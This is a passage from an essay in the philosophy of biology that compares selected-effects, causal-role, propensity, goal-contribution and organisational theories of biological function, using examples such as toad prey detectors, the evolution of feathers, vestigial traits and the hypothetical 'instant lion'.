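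Selection history leaves several candidates for the detector's function, but it excludes many others, such as detecting lead. On every proposed description, a brain-damaged toad that snaps at a large inedible object is wrong and a healthy toad that catches a fly is right. The same ambiguity can arise for an agent trained to play a game.

### Which capacity?

A similar choice arises for theories that ignore history. On Cummins's theory, the function of the T5(2) cells depends on which capacity of the toad we are analysing. If we want to explain how a toad comes to turn towards worm-like shapes more often than towards antiworms, their function is to respond more strongly to the worm-like shapes. If we want to explain how it feeds itself, their function is to help it find food. If we want to explain how an experimenter can lure it with a strip of card, responding to the card is part of their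 function too.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a darker one. If a cell represents whatever it carries information about, one of these cells may at once represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture. Linking the cell to a particular ability requires a narrower notion of representation. Which information is useful also depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls doesn't matter to a rat looking for the food inside, but it may matter a great deal to one looking for a place to climb out.

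A causal-role theorist can accept several answers, since the cells can have one function in an account of vision and another in an account of feeding. Goode and Griffiths hold a similar position, except that they count only effects that contributed to past selection. Being lured by card did not help ancestral toads, so it gives the cells no selected function. Cummins, however, can exclude this effect only by showing that the analysis that includes it is uninteresting. But that analysis does interest neuroscientists, since much of what we know about these cells comes from toads chasing card.

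On Cummins's theory, the snap at the pellet is not an error either, whichever capacity we choose to analyze. If we are explaining how toads turn and snap, the cells do just what they do when the toad catches a fly. If we are explaining how toads feed, the cells make their usual contribution but the toad gets no food, and the theory has no standard by which the cells should have done better.

The propensity and goal-contribution theories do tie function to a benefit, but they face the same ambiguity. A living toad's detector improves the toad's chances of survival by responding to small, dark, moving things, which lets the toad catch flies and so get food. Each step also contributes to the toad's goals. These theories appeal to present benefits instead of past ones, but the chain of effects is the same, so they too need a further rule to pick out one effect as the function.

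## Feathers: traits selected for one use and kept for another

The toad's detector has several effects that help toads at the same time, whereas a feather's useful effects may have appeared one after another, over more than a hundred million years. Feathers now keep birds warm, attract mates and make flight possible, but the earliest ones probably did only one or two of these things. If a trait's function depends on past selection, we need to know which period of selection determines that function.

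### Feathers before flight

*Archaeopteryx*, which lived about 150 million years ago, was for over a century the oldest known bird. Gould and Vrba (1982) note in *Exaptation* that it was thoroughly covered in feathers, although its skeleton suggests that it was capable of only the simplest flight. The palaeontologist John Ostrom had proposed that feathers first evolved as insulation, and that larger ones on the arms then helped the animal to catch insects. Gould and Vrba did not vouch for this story, but they wrote that the discovery of a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers had not evolved for flight.

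In 1996 Chinese palaeontologists described *Sinosauropteryx*, a dinosaur about a metre long with short arms and a coat of simple filaments. *Caudipteryx*, described two years later, had vaned feathers on its hands and tail, but its arms were too short for flight. Both lived about 25 million years after *Archaeopteryx*, so neither was an ancestor of birds. But palaeontologists have since found filaments or feathers on many other dinosaurs, and the simplest explanation is that these animals inherited them from a common ancestor that could not fly.

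This counts against the hypothesis that feathers first evolved for flight, which the ornithologist Alan Feduccia was still defending in 1996. Choosing between insulation and display is harder. A coat of filaments would have trapped heat, but the long feathers on the hands and tail of *Caudipteryx* covered too little of its body to warm it much. Traces of pigment suggest that *Sinosauropteryx* had a striped tail, which may have been either a signal or camouflage. Christopher Dimond and colleagues, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded in 2011 that they needed more information to judge how likely display was compared with other proposals, such as temperature control.

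Newer evidence comes from pterosaurs, flying reptiles related to dinosaurs, whose wings were membranes of skin. In 2022 Aude Cincotta and colleagues described a pterosaur with branched, feather-like structures on its head. The shape of the pigment bodies varied between structures, as in birds with varied colouring, and the researchers took this as support for an early role in signalling. If pterosaurs and dinosaurs inherited these structures from a common ancestor, feathers are older than dinosaurs. However, some palaeontologists doubt that the pterosaur structures are feathers.

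Bock (2000), in *Explanatory History of the Origin of Feathers*, divides the problem into two steps: first reconstructing the changes in form that led from a reptile's scale to a primitive feather, then working out what each form could have done and why selection might have favoured it. Fossils have helped far more with the first step than the second.

### Exaptations and spandrels

Gould and Vrba found that biologists used "adaptation" in two senses. Some, including Bock, applied it to any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce now. Others followed George Williams and applied it only to features that selection had built for their present role. Gould and Vrba kept Williams's sense and coined "exaptation" for a useful feature that selection did not build for its present role. They also reserved "function" for what adaptations do, and called the useful consequences of exaptations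 "effects". So if feathers evolved for warmth and then helped an animal to glide, warming was their function and gliding was an effect.

An exaptation may have had no use at first. The skull bones of a newborn mammal have not yet fused, and the gaps between them, called sutures, let the head change shape as it passes through the birth canal. Darwin accepted that the sutures might be indispensable for birth, but denied that they had evolved for it, because young birds and reptiles also have them and need only get out of a broken egg. He attributed the sutures to the "laws of growth" and thought that mammals had later made use of them in birth.

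In a 1979 essay, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had already named such by-products after the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up its dome. Setting a dome on rounded arches always creates spandrels, although the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that the architect might seem to have planned the arches around them. In biology, a spandrel is a feature that arose as a by-product of other features and not through selection for itself. Skull sutures seem to be spandrels that became exaptations in mammals. If selection had already favoured feathers for warmth or display, the feathers of the first gliders were also exaptations, but not spandrels.

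The new term has had critics from the start. Live Science's *Exaptation* quotes Daniel Dennett's objection that, if we go back far enough, every adaptation developed from structures that had some other use or none. The biology blog post *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) defends the older word "preadaptation" and favors describing a sequence of adaptations. Dennett is right about the ancestry, and Gould and Vrba accept that any complex feature will mix adaptations and exaptations. But we can still ask which parts of a feather selection shaped for flight. The feather's basic design is an exaptation for flight, and Gould and Vrba call the later changes that improved it for flying secondary adaptations.

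Some of the later confusion is about what an exaptation is. In 1991, Gould suggested that exaptation might matter more than adaptation to the new field of evolutionary psychology. *Adaptations Exaptations Spandrels* (1998) responded to this challenge on behalf of that field. In a 2017 article, published fifteen years after Gould's death, Elisabeth Lloyd and Gould complained that some researchers had turned exaptation into a kind of adaptation, with a designed function of its own. These researchers had relied partly on a passage in which Gould misspoke. Lloyd and Gould also complained that others demanded the wrong sort of evidence for exaptations.

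The change affects when feathers count as an exaptation. Under the original definition, the first glider's feathers were an exaptation as soon as they were useful for gliding. If an exaptation must have a designed function, they did not qualify until selection had begun to favour them for gliding, and by then they were becoming an adaptation. The word would then no longer apply to the stage Gould and Vrba invented it to describe. *Exapting Exaptation* reports that the term has been more successful in the study of technology than in biology, and proposes another definition, meant to cover both genetic and cultural evolution.

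### From filament to wing

Suppose insulation did come first. The first animal to grow filaments got them through a mutation, before any selection for them, so on the selected-effects theory they had no function, even if they kept the animal warm. They acquired one over the following generations, as animals with filaments left more offspring than those without. On the propensity theory, they had a function at once, provided being warmer raised the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. A causal-role theorist can also give them a function at once, in an analysis of how the animal kept its temperature steady.

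The theories differ again over the function of feathers when they first helped an animal to glide or fly. Under the causal-role and propensity theories, the feathers have a new function immediately, but under the selected-effects theory they gain it only once selection has favored them for that effect. This can happen before the feathers change shape. If animals with feathers less suited to gliding leave fewer offspring, selection is already preserving the better feathers because they help with gliding.

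Selection then reshaped feathers. In a modern flight feather, tiny hooks fasten the branches together into a firm surface, and the vane is usually narrower on the leading side. Schwartz (1999) argues in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* that no reasonable biologist could attribute all of this to chance or to selection for something else. By this stage, flight is a function of the feather under every theory.

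Ostriches descend from birds that flew, but their feathers have lost the hooks that hold the barbs together, so they hang loose. Millikan's and Neander's definitions of function, as first stated, put no limit on how long ago the selection took place. Ostriches have wing feathers partly because such feathers helped their ancestors fly. It seems to follow that these feathers still have the function of flight and that every ostrich's feathers fail to perform it, but no zoologist would describe a healthy ostrich this way.

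### How recent the selection must be

In 1994, Godfrey-Smith argued that only recent selection counts. On his modern-history theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing F if it persists partly because selection recently favoured it for doing F and so contributing to the fitness of its bearers. Maintenance selection, which removes inferior variants as they arise, is enough to give a trait a function, even if it neither spread the trait nor altered it.

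Schwartz gives the reasons for this restriction. Biologists often know little about a trait's first use, and what they do know may suggest the wrong function. Bone, for example, may have begun as a store of phosphate. Godfrey-Smith also wanted to respect the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between asking what a behaviour is for and asking how it evolved. If any past selection can confer a function, the two questions merge. The modern-history theory separates them, but only by making what a behaviour is for a question about the most recent part of its evolution.

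Godfrey-Smith did not say how recent the selection must be. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, offers a measure based on the fate of useless traits, which tend to shrink or decay because building them takes resources and selection no longer removes defective versions. Animals that have lived in caves for many generations, for example, often have small, poorly working eyes. Griffiths defines an evolutionarily significant period for a trait as one long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, enough variants should arise for the trait to decay noticeably if it were useless. On his account, an effect is a trait's function only if selection favoured the trait for that effect during the last such period, or would have done so if mutations had not been unusually scarce.

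Griffiths can therefore define vestigial traits without requiring them to have shrunk. A trait is a vestige relative to a past function if it has not contributed to fitness by performing that function for an evolutionarily significant period. It is a vestige outright if this is true of all its past functions. Darwin thought that baring the teeth began as preparation for an attack and became a way of showing anger. In humans, baring the teeth is a vestige relative to biting but not a vestige outright. Male ostriches spread their wings in courtship, so their wing feathers may be vestiges relative to flight while still having a function in display.

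Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, treat the human appendix as a plain vestige. It once housed bacteria that digested cellulose, but people no longer need it for that. Sterelny and Griffiths call it an adaptation that is no longer adaptive, because natural selection built it. On both versions of the theory, it therefore had a function and has lost it. Many researchers now suspect that the appendix helps the immune system. If it does, and selection has recently favoured it for this, it is a vestige only with respect to digestion.

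Both versions allow a function to outlast its usefulness for a while. When birds settle on an island without predators and stop flying, their feathers keep the function of flight for some generations. Griffiths regards this as an advantage, because otherwise functions would appear and disappear with every temporary change in the environment. On the causal-role theory, by contrast, a feather loses that function once it stops contributing to flight.

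### Useful traits that selection has left alone

Schwartz accepts the conclusion about vestiges but thinks that requiring recent selection excludes too much. A useful trait may not have varied recently, much as Buller's traits never had a rival. Even if mutations keep producing damaged versions, selection may remove them for a reason unrelated to that use. Suppose a mutation makes feathers slightly worse for flying but also makes chicks so vulnerable to cold that they die in the nest. Selection removes the mutation before any bird carrying it tries to fly, so selection is maintaining normal feathers for warmth, not flight.

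Biologists disabled a gene called *Syk* in mice to confirm its part in the development of certain immune cells. Most of the mice died before or soon after birth, apparently because the gene is also needed for blood vessels. Selection may therefore be maintaining *Syk* for its work in the embryo rather than for its later role in immunity. Biologists can rarely rule out such possibilities, so if the modern-history theory is right, they can rarely be confident of a trait's function.

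Schwartz proposes to separate the two things that the theory had combined. On his "continuing usefulness" account, a trait has the function of doing F if:

1. at some time, perhaps long ago, selection produced, modified or maintained the trait because doing F contributed to fitness; and
2. doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction.

On this account, flight is a function of a swallow's feathers even if selection has not acted on their flying qualities for a million years. Flight is not a function of an ostrich's feathers, because they meet only the first condition.

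Schwartz's theory seems the better one for feathers. The elaborate structure of a feather is good evidence that selection once favoured it for flight, and swallows clearly still depend on flying. Evidence of recent selection for flight is much harder to get. One drawback is that the theory's second condition is a causal-role condition, as Schwartz acknowledges when he explains "contribution" as the trait's causal role in its bearer's capacity to survive and reproduce. His account also explains a little less than Godfrey-Smith's, since a function may explain how a trait came to be as it is but not what has kept it that way.

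In *Biofunctions*, Millikan finds Schwartz's proposal sensible but doubts that we always need it. A human infant dropped into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. Selection may well have favoured this response, perhaps in our distant ancestors, but the response now saves very few lives. Millikan would simply say that it has a function it seldom performs.

### The heron's umbrella

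The black heron of Africa uses its wings to fish as well as to fly. It stands in shallow water, spreads them forward into a canopy, and can see small fish in the shade beneath. Gould and Vrba report that the behaviour appears to have a genetic basis, but that the wings seem no different from those of closely related species that do not fish this way. They conclude that the nervous control of the posture is an adaptation for fishing, while the wing is an exaptation.

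The philosopher Beth Preston argued in 1998 that co-opted uses such as this call for a second concept of function. If all functions are proper functions, we must either deny that the wing has any function in fishing or suppose that selection has already given it one. Preston thought that a trait could have a function in its present use without having been selected for that use. She called this a system function, an idea close to Cummins's.

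Millikan had earlier argued that a trait with a new use has probably been under recent selection for that use, and therefore has a new proper function. In *Biofunctions* she withdraws this claim for one group of traits, those that form part of the surroundings in which another trait evolved. For example, the human birth process evolved in animals that already had skull sutures. A full account of birth has to include the sutures, but easing birth is not their proper function. The heron's wing seems to belong in this group, because the fishing posture evolved in a bird that already had wings.

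Millikan also discusses birds that pluck down from their own breasts to line their nests. These species have probably evolved thicker down as a result. She suggests that selection favoured thicker down because a plucked bird still has to keep itself warm. If so, warming the parent is the proper function of the extra down, and warming the chicks is only a causal role. But parents with more down may also have raised more chicks because they could line their nests better, in which case warming the chicks is a proper function too. Deciding between these histories requires evidence about the birds.

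Millikan would keep the word "exaptation" for this group of traits, because she thinks most other supposed exaptations are old functions in new circumstances. When a dog learns to fetch the newspaper, its mouth is carrying something, as dogs' mouths have long done, and its ability to learn is doing what it evolved to do, so we do not need a separate function of carrying newspapers. Similarly, she argues that people have evolved the ability to learn to use all sorts of objects for their purposes, and that for someone who wears glasses the nose is one more such object.

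She also finds talk of "current use" too loose. Shoulders keep our clothes from falling off, but to call this useful we would have to know what people would be like without shoulders, and that question has no definite answer. About 40 percent of porcupine skeletons have broken or healed bones, probably from falls out of trees, and springy quills must sometimes soften these falls. It is unclear how often this would have to happen before we called it a use of the quills.

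These are good reasons to count exaptations carefully, but Preston's second concept is still needed. Millikan herself gives the sutures a function in Cummins's sense when she explains birth. Some comparisons are also more definite than the one about shoulders. For example, an experimenter can test what a feather contributes to flight by trimming it and watching the bird fly.

### What anatomists can find out

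Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, argue that whole fields of biology depend on causal roles. If they are right, the selected-effects theory leaves out more than the occasional co-opted trait. An anatomist who studies how a fish crushes snails wants to know what each muscle and bone of the jaw does. The fish's diet may be why the anatomist chose the jaw, but it plays no part in the analysis. If the fish turned out to also use its jaws to make mating sounds, the muscles would still do what the anatomist had measured.

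Some anatomists study capacities that an animal never uses. Bock and Gerd von Wahlert suggested in 1965 that one might test a muscle at 40 percent of its resting length, although in life it never contracts by more than 10 percent. They called such unused capacities functions too, which goes further than Cummins does. Selection cannot have favoured a capacity that no animal ever used, but many exaptations come from unused capacities, so evolutionary biologists have reason to study them.

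Amundson and Lauder also describe three obstacles to finding out what selection favoured. The first is that a trait's use may change, as in the case of insect wings. Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested model insects in 1985 and found that very short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped the body warm up. Selection may therefore have enlarged wings for warmth until they were big enough to be useful in flight, and nobody can say when that happened. The second is that many traits are so old that the conditions in which they evolved have vanished. The third is that traits change together. Selection for running endurance in lizards, for example, may also increase heart size, body size and the number of eggs. Biologists may therefore know which effect selection favoured without knowing which trait it favoured for that effect.

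Neander argued that biologists need selected functions because most biological categories, such as "heart", can be defined only by function. Amundson and Lauder call this false. Anatomists mostly classify parts by homology, the relation between parts that different species inherited from a common ancestor. The term "patella", for example, refers to a particular bone whether or not it covers a knee, unlike "kneecap", which names a part by what it does. Even a badly malformed vertebrate heart is recognisable under the microscope, because its muscle has a distinctive structure. Likewise, an ostrich's plume is a feather because of how it grows and what it descends from, whatever its function. This supports Sullivan-Bissett's appeal to structure and descent to explain why a heart that cannot pump is still a heart.

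The obstacles are more serious for some traits than for others. A theory of function can say what a dragonfly's wings are for today even if the change from warming to flying had no exact date. Biologists can also sometimes find evidence of ancient selection, such as the hooks on a flight feather. Even when we cannot discover what selection favoured, it may still have favoured something in particular. Amundson and Lauder recognise this. They call their reservations about selected functions mainly epistemological, or about what biologists can know, and they accept that other fields, such as the study of animal behaviour, use the concept properly.

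The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further reply from function pluralists, that both concepts could still have a place in biology even if palaeontologists could never use the selected-effects concept. Palaeontologists do use it, however. When Dimond and colleagues asked whether early feathers had an "adaptive function" in display or in keeping warm, they were asking why feathers evolved. Palaeontologists can estimate how much heat the filaments of *Sinosauropteryx* would have held in without knowing anything about selection, but the filaments may have held in heat without having evolved to do so.

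## The instant lion: theories of function that need no history

In his 1976 reply to Wright, Boorse supposed that the whole lion species had come into existence one day by chance, without evolution or design. These lions are just like ordinary ones, with hearts that pump blood and keep them alive. But they have no ancestors, so selection has never favoured their hearts for anything. The selected-effects theory therefore implies that their hearts have no function.

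Bigelow and Pargetter extend the idea to a whole world, one that matches ours in every law and particular fact but came into being by chance five minutes ago. No heart in that world would have a selected function. Even a nutcracker would have no function that depended on a designer's intentions, because nobody designed it.

The best-known creature of this kind is Swampman, a replica of a human. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy goes home and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson was interested in thought and language, not organs, and denied that Swampman meant anything by the sounds it made, since it had never learned any words. Teleosemantic theories that rely on evolutionary history lead to a similar conclusion because Swampman's brain has no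 selected functions.

On the causal-role theory, history makes no difference to function. We can analyse the instant lion's circulation just as we analyse any other lion's, and its heart has the same function in the analysis.

### Whether impossible creatures count

Millikan imagines an exact double of you appearing beside you by cosmic accident. She accepts the awkward conclusion that its heart does not have the function of circulating blood and that when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. She compares people who disagree to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. They understand the word, but the usual signs have misled them. Since she is offering a theoretical definition, she does not think that imaginary counterexamples can refute it. Similarly, imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up would not show that water isn't H₂O.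 According to the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, David Papineau defends teleosemantics with the same comparison.

Millikan adds that nothing nearly as complex as your double, and as well equipped to survive and reproduce, has ever existed without a history of selection. If an accident did produce such a thing on some distant planet, she would say only that the signs of purpose are not perfectly reliable.

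Neander cannot give this reply, because she is analysing a concept. But the concept is the one biologists use, so other people's reactions to the instant lion are weak evidence about it. Biologists' own reactions might not be much better, since they have never had to describe an animal without ancestors.

Neander also argues that a notion of function that allows for malfunction cannot be ahistorical. To see why, suppose that chance assembles a single lion with a hole in its septum. The lion will soon die, but its heart is not obviously defective, because nothing in its past made an intact septum the standard. Its heart resembles the hearts of healthy lions, but Millikan's driftwood example showed that resemblance alone doesn't set a standard. If we still feel that the heart is supposed to pump better, we may be borrowing the standard from ordinary lions. We may be doing the same when we say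 that a healthy instant lion's heart is for pumping.

The instant lions could later acquire functions. If they breed, and selection removes cubs with weaker hearts, their descendants' hearts will acquire the function of pumping. On Garson's generalized theory, some functions would appear much sooner, as synapses and habits began to compete within each lion. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that Swampman's thoughts might lack meaning at first but acquire it as his brain adjusts them to its surroundings.

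### The first bearer of a mutation

No lion has ever come into existence by chance, but every trait that selection has favoured was once new. Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, describe a bacterium with a mutation that lets it digest a new type of sugar. The trait helps the bacterium survive, but selection has not yet favoured it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, ask whether such a trait would become functional only in a later generation. Millikan's reply about imaginary cases does not apply here, because useful mutations really happen.

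Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi reply in *Selection is Inescapable* that most mutations modify an existing trait, and that the modified trait inherits the old one's function. Eyes began as patches of light-sensitive cells. When a patch first became folded, it could also register the direction of the light. On their view, the folded patch inherited the function of detecting light, but its sensitivity to direction was only a lucky benefit until selection favoured it and it became a function too. If a wholly new ability appeared from nowhere, as in the X-Men comics, they would say that it was useful but wasn't supposed to do anything.

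This has a strange consequence for the bacterium. Suppose its new ability comes from a change to an enzyme that used to digest a different sugar. If the altered enzyme can no longer digest the old sugar, it is malfunctioning, even though it keeps the bacterium alive. But geneticists talk in much the same way when they call a mutation that disables a gene a "loss-of-function" mutation, even if the loss helps the organism.

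Dong and Piccinini answered in December 2024, in *Rethinking Functions*, that bacteria also acquire useful genes ready-made from viruses, other bacteria or their surroundings. They argue that a gene for antibiotic resistance provides resistance as soon as a bacterium receives it, and that this is already its function. Hundertmark pointed out in a comment that the gene may already have its own selection history. That seems right, so gene transfer is a weaker counterexample than a new mutation.

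Millikan's second branch covers some new things, because a device that evolved to produce novelties can pass a function on to its products. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses such functions in relation to thoughts about things that played no part in human evolution. But these functions do not help with mutations, because a mutation is usually a copying error, not the product of a device that evolved to make it.

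Selected-effects theorists therefore have to accept that a new trait can be useful before it has a function. This counts against their theory only if a rival theory can assign the new trait a function, avoid treating lucky effects as functions, and still explain malfunction.

### Propensities to survive

Bigelow and Pargetter model their theory on fitness, understood as a disposition. An animal can be fit even if it dies young, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. This is the usual answer to the old complaint against Darwin that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase because the fittest are simply those that survive. Similarly, Bigelow and Pargetter hold that a trait has a function just when it gives its bearer a propensity that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat.

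They reach this theory by examining selection. When selection favours a trait, the trait has usually given its bearers a standing tendency to survive. A trait could also last through a long run of flukes, but then we would not say it had a function. They conclude that a trait's function comes from this tendency, which can exist before selection begins. The instant lion's heart therefore has a function from its first beat. The bacterium's new enzyme has one too, if the new sugar is part of its natural habitat. The mutation may die out through bad luck, but if it spreads, it may do so because it has a function.

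Bigelow and Pargetter's theory depends on what counts as a natural habitat, a phrase they accept is vague. After a sudden change, they would apply it at first to the old environment and eventually to the new one. This works for ordinary lions because they have already been living somewhere. But suppose an instant lion appears on an ice sheet. Its tawny coat would hide it in dry grass and expose it on the ice, and nothing about its present state makes the savannah its natural habitat. We could say that the coat has a function relative to the savannah and none relative to the ice, but then we would have given up the idea that it has a function outright.

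Millikan raises the same difficulty for every theory based on present dispositions, using the example of a mouse called Amos. Amos is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide, so we have to specify normal conditions. Millikan argues that these must be something like the conditions in which the dispositions of mice helped them survive in the past. They can't be the average conditions for mice, because if someone threw every other mouse into outer space, Amos's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Nor can they be the best conditions for mice, since those would include a world without cats.

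Malfunction is a related problem for propensity theories. Bigelow and Pargetter count the rest of a healthy body as part of an organ's natural habitat, so a sound heart in an animal with failing kidneys still has its function, because it would help the animal survive if the kidneys were working. Alvin Plantinga objected in 1993 that this is circular, because it explains functions in terms of a habitat that is itself "functioning" and "healthy". Circular or not, the account gives no function to a heart that cannot pump, since that heart would not help even an animal with perfect kidneys. To say that such a heart is malfunctioning, a propensity theorist has to assign functions to types of organ and explain why this heart belongs to the type.

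The theory also has difficulty with accidental benefits. It seems to give heart sounds the function of alerting doctors, which Bigelow and Pargetter admit seems wrong. They suggest we are reluctant to call this a function because the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not anyone listened. They say the theory should perhaps exclude such automatic contributions. But if Darwin was right about skull sutures, they too would be there whether or not they eased birth, so under the same restriction a propensity theorist could not call easing birth a function of the sutures.

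### Contributing to an organism's goals

In the 1977 version of Boorse's goal-contribution theory, a part's normal function is its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class, such as adult females of one species. A part that performs its function much less efficiently than is typical is abnormal.

This works well for a whole species of instant lions, since their hearts typically keep them alive by pumping. A single instant lion is harder to classify. If it counts as a lion because it looks like one, we can compare it with other lions, and a hole in its septum is a defect. If lions have to descend from lions, it is the only member of its class, and whatever its heart does is typical. The first bacterium with a useful mutation raises the opposite problem, because its new ability is not typical of its species. Boorse can say that the new enzyme is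 performing a function, because it contributes to a goal, but not that this is its normal function.

A statistical theory does not count rare, lucky benefits as functions, but it makes a trait's function depend on how most members of the class happen to be doing. Bigelow and Pargetter object that a trait's actual success rate can differ from its propensity to help.

Dong and Piccinini define functions as regular contributions that a type of trait makes to organisms' biological goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. In one of their examples, a person with a headache leaves the office for a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office. The headache saves the person's life, but this is not a function of headaches, because they do not regularly protect people from bombs. The theory also covers artefacts, which contribute to their users' goals, although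 whether an AI system has goals of its own is a further question.

A trait must also perform its function at a rate that suits the situation. Digestion slows during hard exercise, but the gut is not malfunctioning, because the body needs the blood in the muscles. *Teleological Functions*, a further post defending the theory, presents this as an advantage, claiming that no other account had even begun to explain how fast a part ought to work. On this theory, the instant lion's heart has a function at once, and so does the new enzyme if it reliably helps the bacterium.

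Hundertmark and colleagues tested the theory with a pandemic. Suppose pneumonia stops most lungs from supplying enough oxygen. Lungs would no longer make their regular contribution to survival, so they would seem to lose their function just when we most want to say that they are failing to perform it. Dong and Piccinini reply that a trait's function is what it does on the occasions when it does contribute. They borrow an example from a 2014 paper by Garson and Piccinini. A given sperm cell has almost no chance of fertilising an egg, but the relevant probability is conditional:

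P(the sperm fertilises an egg | the sperm contributes to survival or inclusive fitness).

This is very high, because sperm hardly ever contribute in any other way. Likewise, when lungs contribute to survival during the pandemic, they do so by supplying oxygen.

Hundertmark asked in a comment whether any lungs actually have to supply oxygen for the theory to give them that function. If none do, and it is enough that supplying oxygen would be useful, the theory also gives wombs the absurd function of releasing mature eggs, which would be useful if wombs could do it. But if some lungs must actually supply oxygen, a pandemic that disabled every pair would abolish the function. The natural answer, that lungs supplied oxygen before the pandemic and wombs never released eggs, appeals to history, though not to selection.

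Dong and Piccinini also suggest testing whether a contribution is regular enough to be a function by asking whether natural selection could act on it. On their view, selection can favour an effect because it is a function, which reverses the usual order of explanation. Hundertmark took this as confirmation that a theory of function cannot avoid appealing to selection. But requiring only that selection be possible still differs from requiring past selection, because a new mutation can meet only the first requirement.

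The test is less successful at excluding side effects. Dong and Piccinini want the function of nerve cells to be signalling, not producing heat. But the heat might help warm an animal in a cold climate, regularly enough for selection to act on it. They mention this objection in their reply but answer with an easier example, that hair does not have the function of slowing bullets. If selection could act on the heat, warming is a function by their test, whether or not selection has ever favoured nerve cells for it.

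### Parts that maintain what maintains them

The organisational theory, against which Garson used the example of panic disorder, bases functions on the way living things keep themselves going. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define functions as causal relations subject to "closure", which means roughly that the parts and the whole organism depend on each other. Chen quotes their three conditions. In simpler words, a type of trait has a function in a system if:

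1. it contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait; and
3. the system is organisationally differentiated, with parts that contribute in different ways.

A heart circulates blood, which keeps the animal alive, and the living animal supplies the heart with oxygen and nutrients. The third condition, which requires specialised parts, excludes simple self-maintaining things such as a candle flame, which keeps itself burning by melting wax.

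The new enzyme meets these conditions as soon as the bacterium is living on the new sugar and using the energy to make more of the enzyme. The instant lion did not produce its own heart, but it begins to maintain the heart with the first beat. If the second condition requires production as well as maintenance, the heart has no function until the lion's body has renewed some of the tissue.

This theory also provides a standard for the damaged instant lion. Its other organs need more blood than the leaking heart can deliver, and the lion will die unless they get it. We can discover this without looking at other lions or at a natural habitat. But the mismatch alone does not show which part is at fault, since the lion would also survive if its other organs needed less blood. We blame the heart because we know how lions' hearts and muscles usually compare.

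Organisational theories can also count lucky benefits as functions. Suppose a doctor hears an abnormal heart sound and saves the patient's life. The sound has helped to maintain the patient, whose body goes on producing it. An organisational theorist could answer that heart sounds in general make no such contribution, but would then have to say how common a contribution must be, as Dong and Piccinini do.

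Reproductive traits are a more serious problem. Semen leaves the male that produces it and does nothing to keep him alive, so it seems to fail the first condition. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by treating parent and offspring as parts of a larger self-maintaining organisation. Semen helps maintain this organisation by connecting one generation to the next.

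Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this response turns the theory into the kind it was meant to replace. Their example is a donkey. In a published correction to the paper, Artiga and Martínez set out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Donkey semen has helped to maintain the organisation of a donkey lineage by helping donkeys to reproduce.
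2. That organisation produces and maintains semen.
3. So this donkey's semen exists because semen helped its ancestors to reproduce.

The last step is what an etiological theorist would say. In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido reply that Artiga and Martínez have misunderstood closure. They say closure is a network of mutual dependence considered apart from time, and the relevant system is not the lineage. Donkeys and their semen depend on each other, whichever came first.

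This reply is hard to accept for instant lions. They produce semen but did not come from it, so only half of the mutual dependence exists unless they have cubs. An organisational theorist who wants their semen to have a function already must appeal to what it is likely to do, as a propensity theorist would, or to what semen has done in other lions. Artiga and Martínez therefore seem right about reproductive traits, although a heart's function can be explained without reference to a lineage, because the heart helps to maintain the animal that maintains it.

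### Functions as causes

García-Valdecasas and Deacon think that selected-effects theories look for functions in the wrong place. An organism has to do physical work to stay alive, and natural selection does none of that work. In their view, selection is a passive filter that blocks some organisms and lets others through. From this they argue that the theory:

- has no criterion for separating proper functions from incidental ones;
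- cannot distinguish neutral, incidental and malfunctioning traits, and so treats benefit to the organism as irrelevant;
- leaves out the work that makes survival and reproduction possible; and
- leads to a vicious regress, because traits must already be functioning before selection can preserve them.

They would instead define function as work that, while it is being done, counters the organism's tendency to fall into disorder. On that definition, the instant lion's heart has a function as soon as it does such work.

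The charge of regress fails because selection for hearts that pump requires only that ancestral hearts pumped, not that pumping was already their function. As Hundertmark points out in his exchange with Dong and Piccinini, selected-effects theorists agree that traits have useful dispositions before selection acts on them, and deny only that these dispositions are functions. The theory can also use Sober's distinction to separate proper functions from incidental effects. But García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right that a selected function does nothing in the living animal. A lion's heart keeps it alive by contracting, whatever happened to its ancestors.

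In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) concedes that selected functions lack this causal power but argues that they still help physiologists explain how bodies work. For example, a physiologist describing normal circulation has to leave out leaking valves and blocked arteries, and a standard of normal functioning determines what to leave out.

Bigelow and Pargetter raise a different objection, that explaining a trait's survival by its function is circular if the function consists in having helped the trait's bearers to survive. On their theory, the function comes first and helps to explain the survival. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) defends etiological theories by replying that this approach misses the problem they were meant to solve, which was to explain why the trait is there.

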